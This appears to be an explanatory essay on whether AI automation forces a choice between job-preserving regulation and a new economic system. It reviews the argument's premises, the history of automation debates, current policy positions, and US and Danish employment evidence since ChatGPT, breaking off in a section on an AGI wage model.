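# Whether AI-driven automation must either be regulated to preserve jobs or lead to a new economic system

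## The dilemma and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some paid work, such as writing computer code and answering customers, and the companies that build it expect it to do far more. Most households live mainly on wages, and economists, politicians and AI executives disagree about what a society should do if machines take over a large part of paid work. One common argument is that a society has only two options. It can regulate AI strictly, which keeps people in their jobs but gives up most of the extra output that AI could bring. Or it can let automation proceed, in which case it will have to replace its wage-based economic system.

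Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Unrestricted AI will remove most paid work.
2. Strict regulation would preserve that work.
3. Such regulation would forfeit most of AI's productivity gain.
4. An economy without widespread paid work cannot keep its present order.
5. No other policy is available.

People who press the dilemma rarely state all five premises, and may argue at length for only the first. Two people who agree that AI will take most jobs can still disagree about the other four. The first four premises are forecasts of what would happen under some condition. The fifth is about which laws and institutions a society could adopt, and a single workable counterexample would refute it.

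### Tasks, jobs and output

A receptionist at a dental practice answers the telephone, books appointments, sends reminders, files insurance claims, takes payments and calms nervous patients. Each of these units of work is a task, and together they make up the job. Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine or a computer program. If the practice buys software that books appointments and sends reminders, it has automated two tasks, but the receptionist still has a somewhat different job.

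OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) relies on the same distinction to sort 921 occupations, covering 148 million US jobs, by how AI might affect them. It explains that AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without ending the occupation. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, or the work may require physical presence. Lower prices may also raise demand enough that employment grows. As an AI company, OpenAI has an obvious interest in that message, but the distinction is standard in labour economics, and it matters for premise 1, which is about paid work, not tasks.

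Productivity is output per hour of work. Economists also use total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, including equipment and software. Suppose four people at the practice each work forty hours a week and together treat 160 patients, or one patient per hour of work. If the software halves the receptionist's hours, the practice treats the same 160 patients in 140 hours, and productivity rises by about 14 per cent. The practice could instead keep the receptionist on full time to fill cancelled appointments. If it then treated 180 patients in the original 160 hours, productivity would rise by 12.5 per cent and nobody would lose any hours.

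The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and it can also be calculated for a single business. If the practice has $16,000 a week left after buying supplies and pays $10,000 of that to its staff, its labour share is 62.5 per cent. Cutting twenty receptionist hours a week at $20 an hour saves $400 and lowers the share to 60 per cent, ignoring the cost of the software. If the practice instead keeps all its staff and sees 180 patients at the old prices, it has $18,000 a week, and the labour share drops to about 56 per cent if total pay stays at $10,000. Employment and the labour share can move separately, so "workers lose out" can mean that there are fewer jobs or that workers receive a smaller share of income.

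### How the conclusion depends on the premises

The argument assumes that a society must choose between strict regulation and no restriction (premise 5). Without restriction, most paid work disappears (premise 1), which ends the present economic system (premise 4). Under strict regulation, the work remains (premise 2), but the society forgoes most of the productivity gain (premise 3). The society therefore either keeps its jobs without most of the gain, or loses most of them and changes its economic system. An economic system here means the institutions that determine who owns productive assets, how production is directed and how people receive income.

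This conclusion no longer follows if any one premise is false. If premise 1 is false, most people would keep working for pay even if a society left AI unregulated, so it would have nothing to give up. If premise 2 is false, the jobs would disappear even under regulation, and by premise 4 the existing economic system would disappear too. Both options would then end the same way, with regulation only lowering output in the meantime. If premise 3 is false, a society can keep the jobs and still get most of the gain from AI. If premise 4 is false, existing institutions would continue even after most people stopped working for pay, perhaps with higher taxes and much larger pension and benefit payments. If premise 5 is false, there is a third option, which may avoid both losses.

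"Either/or" combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the options are exhaustive, so every available policy is one of the two. The second is that they are mutually exclusive, so no society can have both. The first can be true without the second, as when a restaurant serves only soup and salad but lets a customer order both.

The first claim plainly depends on premise 5. The second must depend on it too, because a mixture of the two courses is itself another policy. A country could protect teaching jobs by law, let warehouses and call centres automate, and pay every citizen a dividend from the proceeds. It could also restrict automation for twenty years and then change its economic system. Anyone who defends the dilemma needs to explain why such mixtures are impossible or would fail. Premise 3 supports a different claim, that people cannot have both the jobs and the gain,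 although they want both.

Premise 1 is also a strong claim, because it concerns "most paid work". Someone who expects AI to abolish one job in ten does not hold it, however alarming that loss would be. The premises also give no dates. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all work by 2060, and to do little harm to employment before 2040, accepts premise 1 but has no reason to think the choice is urgent.

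### From the Luddites to Martin Ford

Rulers were rejecting machines to protect jobs long before anyone had a theory of how machines affect employment. The Roman emperor Vespasian refused a cheap method of moving heavy goods so that hauliers could keep earning a living. Elizabeth I declined to grant William Lee a patent for a knitting machine because it might put textile workers out of work. By the 1810s, when the English textile workers known as Luddites were breaking machinery, the British state was protecting the machines instead, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

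The economist David Ricardo gave the workers' fear a theoretical basis. In 1821 he withdrew his earlier opinion that machinery benefited every class, arguing that an employer who puts more capital into machines may have less left for wages, so profits can rise while the demand for workers falls. Jean-Baptiste Say replied that supply creates its own demand, and that displaced workers would find other jobs once markets had adjusted. Say's view largely prevailed, and by the 1870s the question had faded in Britain as living standards rose for workers too.

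In 1930, John Maynard Keynes revived the idea that machines could put people out of work, under the name "technological unemployment". He meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. Keynes called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that within a century people might need to work only about fifteen hours a week. His prediction contains something of both halves of the later dilemma, the loss of work and a changed society, but Keynes welcomed the change.

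The modern version is gloomier. In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin argued that computers were displacing people in farming, manufacturing and services at once, which left no growing sector to absorb them. He proposed a shorter working week and public support for community work. Martin Ford, a futurist and former software entrepreneur, added in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that machines do not buy what they make, so an economy that stops paying wages also loses its buyers. According to Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026), Ford still argues that if jobs stop giving consumers purchasing power, some other mechanism will have to. This is the most economic form of premise 4. For most of the period between Ricardo and Ford, mainstream economists rejected premise 1 and so had little reason to consider the others.

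### Who holds each half today

Elon Musk, whose companies build both AI and robots, has come closest to stating the automation half of the dilemma. In 2024 he said that in a benign scenario "probably none of us will have a job" (Mills Rodrigo, *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, 2026). In April 2026 he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). Together these statements express premises 1 and 4, that jobs will disappear and that income must reach people by another route. Yet at the White House in September 2026 Musk predicted that AI would transform work and raise the demand for human labour (Hilotin, *Elon Musk*, 2026), which is consistent with his 2024 forecast only if the two refer to different periods.

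Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed position more openly. Mills Rodrigo quotes his 2019 prediction that "entire classes of jobs will go away and not come back", and a similar one from 2023. In May 2026 Altman told a conference in Sydney that fewer entry-level office jobs had gone than expected, and that the "jobs apocalypse" some AI companies talk about was unlikely, though the risk remained (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026). In early June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want".

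Altman now doubts premise 1, at least in its drastic form, but still seems to hold something like premise 4. In March 2026 Altman said that societies have spent centuries learning to manage scarcity and must now quickly learn to manage abundance, which he called "a real change to how capitalism has worked". He added that capitalism has also depended on a degree of balance between labour and capital, and that this changes if people struggle to outwork a GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. He did not think anyone knew what to do, as Lichtenberg reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (2026). Altman's company, OpenAI, has used similar language. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* opens with "a new phase of economic and social organization", although a few lines later it defends capitalism as an effective system, and *Industrial policy for the Intelligence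 Age* (2026) includes the line "incremental policy updates won't be enough".

In an essay that Knight quotes in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour by a large amount, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. One can accept this conditional without accepting premise 1. Some politicians have also become more open to such support. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has allowed that basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, deserves serious consideration, according to Mureithi (2026) in *AI, the Future of Work*. In the United States, Sperling (2026), a former White House economic adviser, complained in *On AI* that political leaders increasingly turn to an "AI dividend" for every citizen and have forgotten the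 goal of full employment. Sperling objects, in effect, to treating the loss of jobs as settled.

People who fully accept the regulation half of the dilemma are harder to find. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts came close in October 2024, when their union went on strike with a ban on port automation among its demands. Tyler Turner, president of a union of American office workers, has argued that labour should unite against the construction of data centres because of the AI they make possible. But American unions disagree, and Mills Rodrigo attributes this partly to the steady work that data centres have given electricians, carpenters and plumbers in a weak construction market. Don Slaiman of an electricians' local in the Washington area wrote in defence of the building boom, and the building trades unions have a partnership with OpenAI.

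Other union leaders want a say in how employers use AI, and money for the workers it displaces. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, the transport workers' union, and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers both endorsed a Senate bill in September 2026. O'Brien praised it for putting "working people at the table", in a statement in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The bill would require the companies that benefit most from AI to invest in American workers, and a federal trust fund would support workers, jobseekers and communities, according to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). It would not forbid firms to replace workers. Senator Ron Wyden's bill, covered in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks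 if the jobless rate jumped. In Canada, the public employees' union CUPE (2026) has asked the federal government for transparency, consultation and legal protections. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series with the technology institute of the main US union federation, argues for stronger bargaining rights. These proposals are attempts at a third course, and anyone who proposes one is rejecting premise 5, even if they have never heard the dilemma.

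### Rules for jobs and rules for safety

"Strict regulation" in premises 2 and 3 means job-preserving regulation, which is meant to keep people employed by forbidding, limiting or slowing the replacement of workers by machines. Many of the AI rules that politicians propose have other aims. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants technology firms to be liable for attacks by AI agents, which are programs that act on their own. Such a law would succeed if it stopped the attacks, even if employers went on replacing staff with AI, an outcome that would count as failure for a job-preserving rule.

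OpenAI made a similar distinction when it sorted its twenty ideas. Eleven are economic, and none of those is a limit on automation. They include a public investment fund and a formal voice for workers in how employers use AI. The other nine include audits of powerful models and plans for containing dangerous ones.

Unions also ask for safety rules, and these requests are easily mistaken for support for keeping machines out of workplaces. In September 2026, Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), called for a licensing regime and an effective regulator. In *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*, Donnelly (2026) based the case on those fears, though she also considered what AI means for workers. When the Australian government later announced mandatory protections and a dedicated regulator, the ACTU welcomed them in *Unions strongly welcome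 PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*.

A rule can still have effects beyond its aim. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the ban worked, it would also delay any job losses superintelligence would cause. Sanders has separately proposed a national moratorium on building data centres, which would slow all AI, whatever its purpose.

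Driverless lorries are the most awkward case. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and lawsuits as the vehicles move from testing to deployment. A law requiring a person in the cab might prevent crashes, and it would keep someone employed whether or not it did. Legislators could vote for it for either reason or both. Their reasons would become clear only if driverless lorries proved safer than human drivers, because only the employment case for the law would then remain.

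## Whether AI is reducing the number of jobs

Premise 1 is a forecast that AI will remove most paid work if nobody restricts it. American employers rarely need permission to replace office staff with AI, so US employment since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is a partial test. It is partial because people who accept the premise may mean much stronger AI than firms have used so far. Employment also depends on more than what machines can do, which is what Ricardo and Say argued about.

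### How automation changes the demand for workers

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used model of how automation affects work. Their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each of which firms assign to people or machines. In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so if people do 60 of 100 tasks, the labour share is 60 per cent.

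Now software takes over six of those tasks. People are left with 54, and the labour share falls to 54 per cent. This is the displacement effect. If national income stayed the same, total pay would fall by a tenth.

But income should grow, because a firm has no reason to automate a task unless a machine does it more cheaply. The saving lowers prices or leaves someone with more to spend, and some of the extra spending goes on the 54 tasks that people still do. Economists call this the productivity effect. Total pay is the labour share multiplied by national income, so income has to grow by about 11 per cent (60 ÷ 54) to return total pay to its original level. A machine that costs only slightly less than the worker it replaces will not produce that much growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies, and their model implies that automation can hurt workers more when it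 saves a little money than when it saves a lot.

The third effect, reinstatement, comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. For example, firms that draft contracts with AI may need someone to check the drafts. If three new human tasks replace three old machine tasks, people do 57 of the 100 tasks, and income needs to grow by only about 5 per cent to restore total pay. In the model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share.

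All three effects concern total pay. The number of jobs may not change in the same way, because the same total can go to many people on low wages or fewer people on high wages.

In the model, the three effects need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from industry data that US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, reinstatement had weakened, and productivity had grown more slowly. These changes all came before ChatGPT. Reinstatement depends on there being tasks that people do better than machines, and AGI would by definition leave few or none.

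### The lump of labour fallacy

Economists often answer fears about automation by citing the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. If it did, every task a machine took over would leave less for people to do. Critics first used the phrase against the idea that a shorter working day would cut unemployment by spreading the available work. Farming is the standard counterexample for machines. Food production employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, but the other 39 per cent did not end up unemployed.

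In the task model, someone who commits the fallacy counts the displacement effect and ignores the other two effects. Correcting the mistake shows that the amount of work can grow, but not that it will grow enough or that employers will give the new work to people. Someone who accepts premise 1 can agree that the amount of work isn't fixed, and expect it to grow hugely with machines doing nearly all of the additional tasks.

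The farming example is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Tractors could not work in factories or keep accounts, so people who left farming could take those jobs. Whether office workers displaced by AI can also find other work depends on what AI cannot do, and the history of tractors is not evidence about that. The shift out of farming also took a century, so much of it happened as farmers retired and their children chose other work.

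### When higher productivity adds jobs to an industry

Within one industry, the effect of automation on employment depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, *e*, roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor of *g* and prices fall in line with costs, to 1/*g* of their old level. The quantity sold then grows by a factor of *g*^*e*. Since each worker now produces *g* times as much, employment changes by a factor of *g*^*e* ÷ *g*, or *g*^(*e*−1).

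If output per worker rises by a quarter (*g* = 1.25) and *e* = 2, sales grow by 56 per cent and employment by 25 per cent. If *e* = 1, employment does not change. If *e* = 0.5, sales grow by only 12 per cent and employment falls by about 11 per cent.

This calculation treats wages as the industry's only cost, which flatters the result. If wages are half of all costs and the other half does not change, a 25 per cent rise in output per worker cuts the cost of each unit by only 10 per cent. Prices then fall less and sales grow less:

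| Elasticity of demand | Change in jobs if wages are the whole cost | Change in jobs if wages are half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | 0% | −11% |
| 2 | +25% | −1% |

When wages are half the cost, the elasticity must exceed about 2.1 for employment to grow. The threshold is higher if the firm pays fees for the AI or keeps part of the saving as profit.

Demand for food is inelastic because people can eat only so much, so farms needed fewer workers as machines improved. Demand for software may be more elastic. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that job postings for software developers, one of the occupations most exposed to AI, grew faster than other postings over the year to July 2026. That would fit elastic demand, although the boom in building AI products must account for some of the growth.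 This reasoning also leaves out the rest of the economy. Customers who save money on one product spend it on others, which supports jobs elsewhere even when the automated industry shrinks.

### Total employment since ChatGPT

Researchers cannot directly observe which jobs AI has removed, so most score each occupation by its exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of its tasks a language model could speed up. They then check whether employment in highly exposed occupations has diverged from employment elsewhere. Exposure scores do not forecast job losses. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks employment by exposure, acknowledges in a note that its scores ignore the elasticity of demand, which is how much demand responds when AI makes things cheaper.

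Across the whole workforce, these comparisons show very little effect of AI on jobs. SIEPR's economists divided US workers into fifths by exposure to AI. Since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, which looks like a general softening of the labour market. Yale University's Budget Lab found hardly any link between exposure and total employment in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that a follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn found no link after allowing for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations.

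The Lab's own payroll figures are slightly less reassuring. Since ChatGPT's release, employment has grown by 1.1 per cent a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed fifth.

When the Census Bureau asked firms directly, only 5 per cent reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. The same SIEPR review cites a study by the payments company Ramp in which firms that adopted AI increased their employment by 10 per cent over the following two years. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, so the study is weak evidence that AI caused the increase.

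In the latest monthly figures, the US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The government also cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. Yet the unemployment rate slipped to 4 per cent, its lowest since January 2025. Lower immigration can explain this combination, because an economy with fewer new workers needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment down. Retail, transport and finance lost jobs, while health care and manufacturing gained them. Finance is the only shrinking sector where AI is an obvious possible cause, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to interest rates and inflation instead. The overall loss was also small, at about one US job in 25,000. Monthly figures swung much further in 2026, from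 a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

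The 1.5 million missing jobs are the gap between the actual number of jobs and the number projected by extending a past trend. Roughly half of those jobs never existed, and the total would change if the trend started in a different year. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the organization's partners and reports that it has over $500 million to spend on helping workers change careers.

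Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, it would have reduced the number of jobs in the country by about 1%. For Premise 1 to be true, the loss would have to be more than fifty times as large.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of trouble is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment in the records of ADP, which handles payroll for one in six US workers. The records give each worker's age and, for many, an exact occupation, so the paper can compare people of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI. A revision released in August 2026 includes data up to June.

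It found no widespread displacement across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

In a note on the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that since November 2022, employment of young people had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. The 19 per cent gap compares these two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so it is not a 19 per cent fall in employment. Growth in less exposed jobs, such as home health aide, therefore accounts for nearly half of the gap, and losses in more exposed jobs,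 such as software developer, account for the rest.

Several details are consistent with AI being a cause. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly work alongside it. Employment of young workers also fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers rose in those that rely on practice and mentoring. This is roughly what one would expect, since language models learn from text.

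Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive and list reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it emerged before firms made much use of generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The gap could also reflect a bad few years at firms with many exposed jobs, so it is important to check whether it holds among young people within the same firm. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a relative decline of 13 per cent after allowing for such shocks. With improved data, these estimates still show a relative decline but are more sensitive to the exact method.

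Government records offer partial support. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found in Census data that industries more exposed to AI had hired fewer early-career workers, and that the association held in most sectors. The drop appears right after ChatGPT's release, which raises doubt that AI caused it, because the AI of 2022 could do little. Some of Tucker's estimates also show trends shifting earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

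*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored each college major by the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates usually entered, so that later career choices could not affect the score. According to the paper's Census Bureau page, new graduates from the most exposed majors had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

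The most recent study of graduate unemployment contrasts with these results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the Current Population Survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. It focused on June, July and August 2026 because new graduates look for work in those months, and their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. If AI was keeping graduates from finding jobs, that summer was a good time to detect it.

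Unemployment among young graduates did not spike in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, whom official unemployment statistics leave out. Including them made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

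These findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop is no longer in the ADP count of young programmers, but isn't unemployed either. Fairlie and Wu's headline comparison also averages over all recent graduates, including nurses and others whose work AI has barely affected. And a household survey reaches only a limited number of recent graduates each month, so a modest rise in their unemployment could go undetected. The studies are compatible with AI having made some graduates' first jobs scarcer and worse paid without leaving many more graduates out of work.

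In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed across the broader economy. Irwin and Brown report the Burning Glass researchers' warning that young people may lose the chance to gain the experience they need for later promotion.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

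An exposure score records what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone used it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) measured actual use in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. It linked their answers to government records of monthly earnings and hours. It could then compare how pay and hours had changed since ChatGPT arrived for workers and employers who had taken up chatbots and for similar ones who had not.

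They found that using a chatbot had, on average, almost no effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. The same was true for people who used chatbots daily and in each of the eleven occupations.

This was the case even though, according to the summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, about 43 per cent of the Danish workers had employers who encouraged chatbots and only 6 per cent had employers who banned them. Most users said that they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, which is a small-scale example of reinstatement. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have switched occupations, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points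 faster than other workers' earnings.

In Denmark, as in the United States, early-career employment fell in occupations exposed to AI. But it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did, which Humlum and Vestergaard take as evidence that AI adoption did not cause the decline.

In the US, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Much of the disagreement may result from how each study identifies adopters. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what their employers did about AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger inferred adoption from the AI skills requested in job advertisements, and the Danish team doubts that this captures the use of ordinary chatbots. But firms that advertise for AI specialists may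 be making more drastic changes than firms that give everyone a chatbot licence, and their junior jobs might be at greater risk.

The Danish comparison of adopters with non-adopters also cannot detect job losses that fall on both groups. Employers who have not adopted AI may still hold back on hiring because they expect to adopt it soon, or because they are losing business to competitors who already have. More importantly, the records end in December 2024, so they cover a period when firms used chatbots that answered questions, before they made much use of agents that carry out long assignments on their own.

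### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic

Rising interest rates are the leading alternative explanation for the trouble in occupations exposed to AI. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates steeply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* argues that young workers suffered from this "classic macroeconomic shock", the sharpest tightening of monetary policy in four decades, and not from technology. The timing supports that argument, since SIEPR cites two papers that date the decline in hiring in exposed occupations to the months between the Federal Reserve's move and ChatGPT's release.

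Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. It also persists when they exclude technology firms and allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. SIEPR points out that in an earlier round of these checks, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. That timing makes AI a more believable cause, since by then the models were much better and many more firms used them. Interest rates most likely account for much of the initial drop in 2022 and 2023, and for less of what followed. Later data may be harder to interpret because the Federal Reserve is raising rates again. Brown reports that it is widely expected to do so in December for the second time since September.

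The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI, because jobs done entirely on a computer are usually both easy to do from home and exposed to language models. New employees learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so remote firms have a reason to prefer experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in AI-exposed jobs, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that recent graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allowed remote work. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after controlling for remote work.

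Many firms also hired too many people during the pandemic and have been shrinking since. This explanation works best for layoffs at technology firms, and it probably accounts for some of the fall in white-collar jobs since April 2023. It explains less of the ADP results, because by November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, and the later decline took them below it.

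Employers increasingly cite AI when they announce layoffs. SIEPR notes that economists and some industry leaders are sceptical of this explanation, and that some firms seem to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment. An employer that lays people off to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but has not automated any work. If such layoffs are common, people can lose their jobs because of AI before it is able to do their work, but those losses might reverse when the investment boom ends.

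General weakness in the labour market also contributes to unemployment among new graduates, which reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI, and that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations with strong recent growth.

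AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed occupations since about 2024. The size of that effect is uncertain, and Denmark is a counterexample for the period its data cover. The evidence does not support the claim that AI has already noticeably reduced total employment.

### How much of a job AI can do

Most experiments with AI test it on individual tasks. SIEPR's review includes a call centre where an AI assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15 per cent, with gains of about 30 per cent for novices and none for the most skilled. In another experiment, programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, finished a set task 56 per cent faster. Both results concern people who kept their jobs and worked with AI, whereas Premise 1 depends on AI being able to do most of the work without them.

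Replacing the person entirely is harder, because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose work SIEPR summarises, describe AI's abilities as "jagged" because it can greatly improve performance on one task and worsen it on another. In an experiment in Kenya, researchers gave entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled ones earned lower revenues and profits than those who worked without it, because they were more likely to act on generic advice that did not suit their business. Better performers selected the suggestions that suited their business.

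In a milder case from medicine, software that takes notes for doctors may save them a little time but makes occasional mistakes that they have to catch. These studies were all published between 2023 and 2025, so they tested older models than the ones firms can buy now. They show where AI needed supervision then, and may well understate what it can do today.

Success on separate tasks also overstates how much of a job AI can do alone. If an AI agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step of a five-step project, it completes the whole project about 3 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, it completes the project 33 per cent of the time, and with a 99 per cent chance, 95 per cent of the time. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real steps are not independent and an agent can often try again. If real projects follow a similar pattern, AI could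 seem unable to do a job for a long time and then become able to do it fairly quickly, as its reliability on each step approaches 100 per cent.

Few firms have tried to hand whole jobs over to AI. About 20 per cent of US firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, and SIEPR reports that these firms mostly use it in only one or two business functions or only occasionally. AI's small effect on total employment may therefore be partly due to how little firms have used it, and not only to what it cannot do.

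Employers can also cut jobs before AI can do a whole job. If AI reliably does half the work of ten people, five can do the rest, unless lower prices bring in enough new business to keep all ten busy. Human resources executives describe firms merging roles and avoiding new hires where AI can automate many of the tasks. The ADP data in the young-workers study end in June 2026 and the Danish records end in December 2024, so neither covers employers' responses to models released after those dates.

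## Work and wages if AI can do every job

The employment figures up to 2026 concern AI that can do parts of some jobs. Premise 1 is more plausible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Still, economists who model AGI often find that people keep working, for wages that may be high or low.

The dilemma merges three outcomes that can occur separately. People could have no jobs. They could have jobs that pay very little, as most people did before the Industrial Revolution. Or they could have jobs at decent pay while wages become a tiny share of national income, because income from machines has grown so much.

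### Wages equal to the cost of replacement

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends the task model to an economy with AGI. Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute is enough to do each kind of work without human help, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. Compute means the computing resources that run AI and, for physical work, also the energy that machines need.

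Firms would leave some work to people even if AI could do all of it, because compute is limited at any moment and using it for one task means not using it for another. Which work they automate depends on whether it is a bottleneck or supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Possible examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and academic economics.

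In the model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained power lines. The amount of maintenance would stay fixed while growing compute expanded the rest of the economy, so the price of maintenance would rise. The model assumes that compute could do the same work at a finite cost, so the price would eventually exceed that cost and firms would start using machines. They might still employ people alongside the machines.

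Today people and computers mostly multiply each other's output, since an engineer with a better computer gets more done. Once AI does some of every bottleneck task, hiring a person adds exactly as much as some extra quantity of compute would. Leaving supplementary work aside, output approaches a simple sum:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the compute in machines, *H* is human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and *A* is the output per unit of compute.

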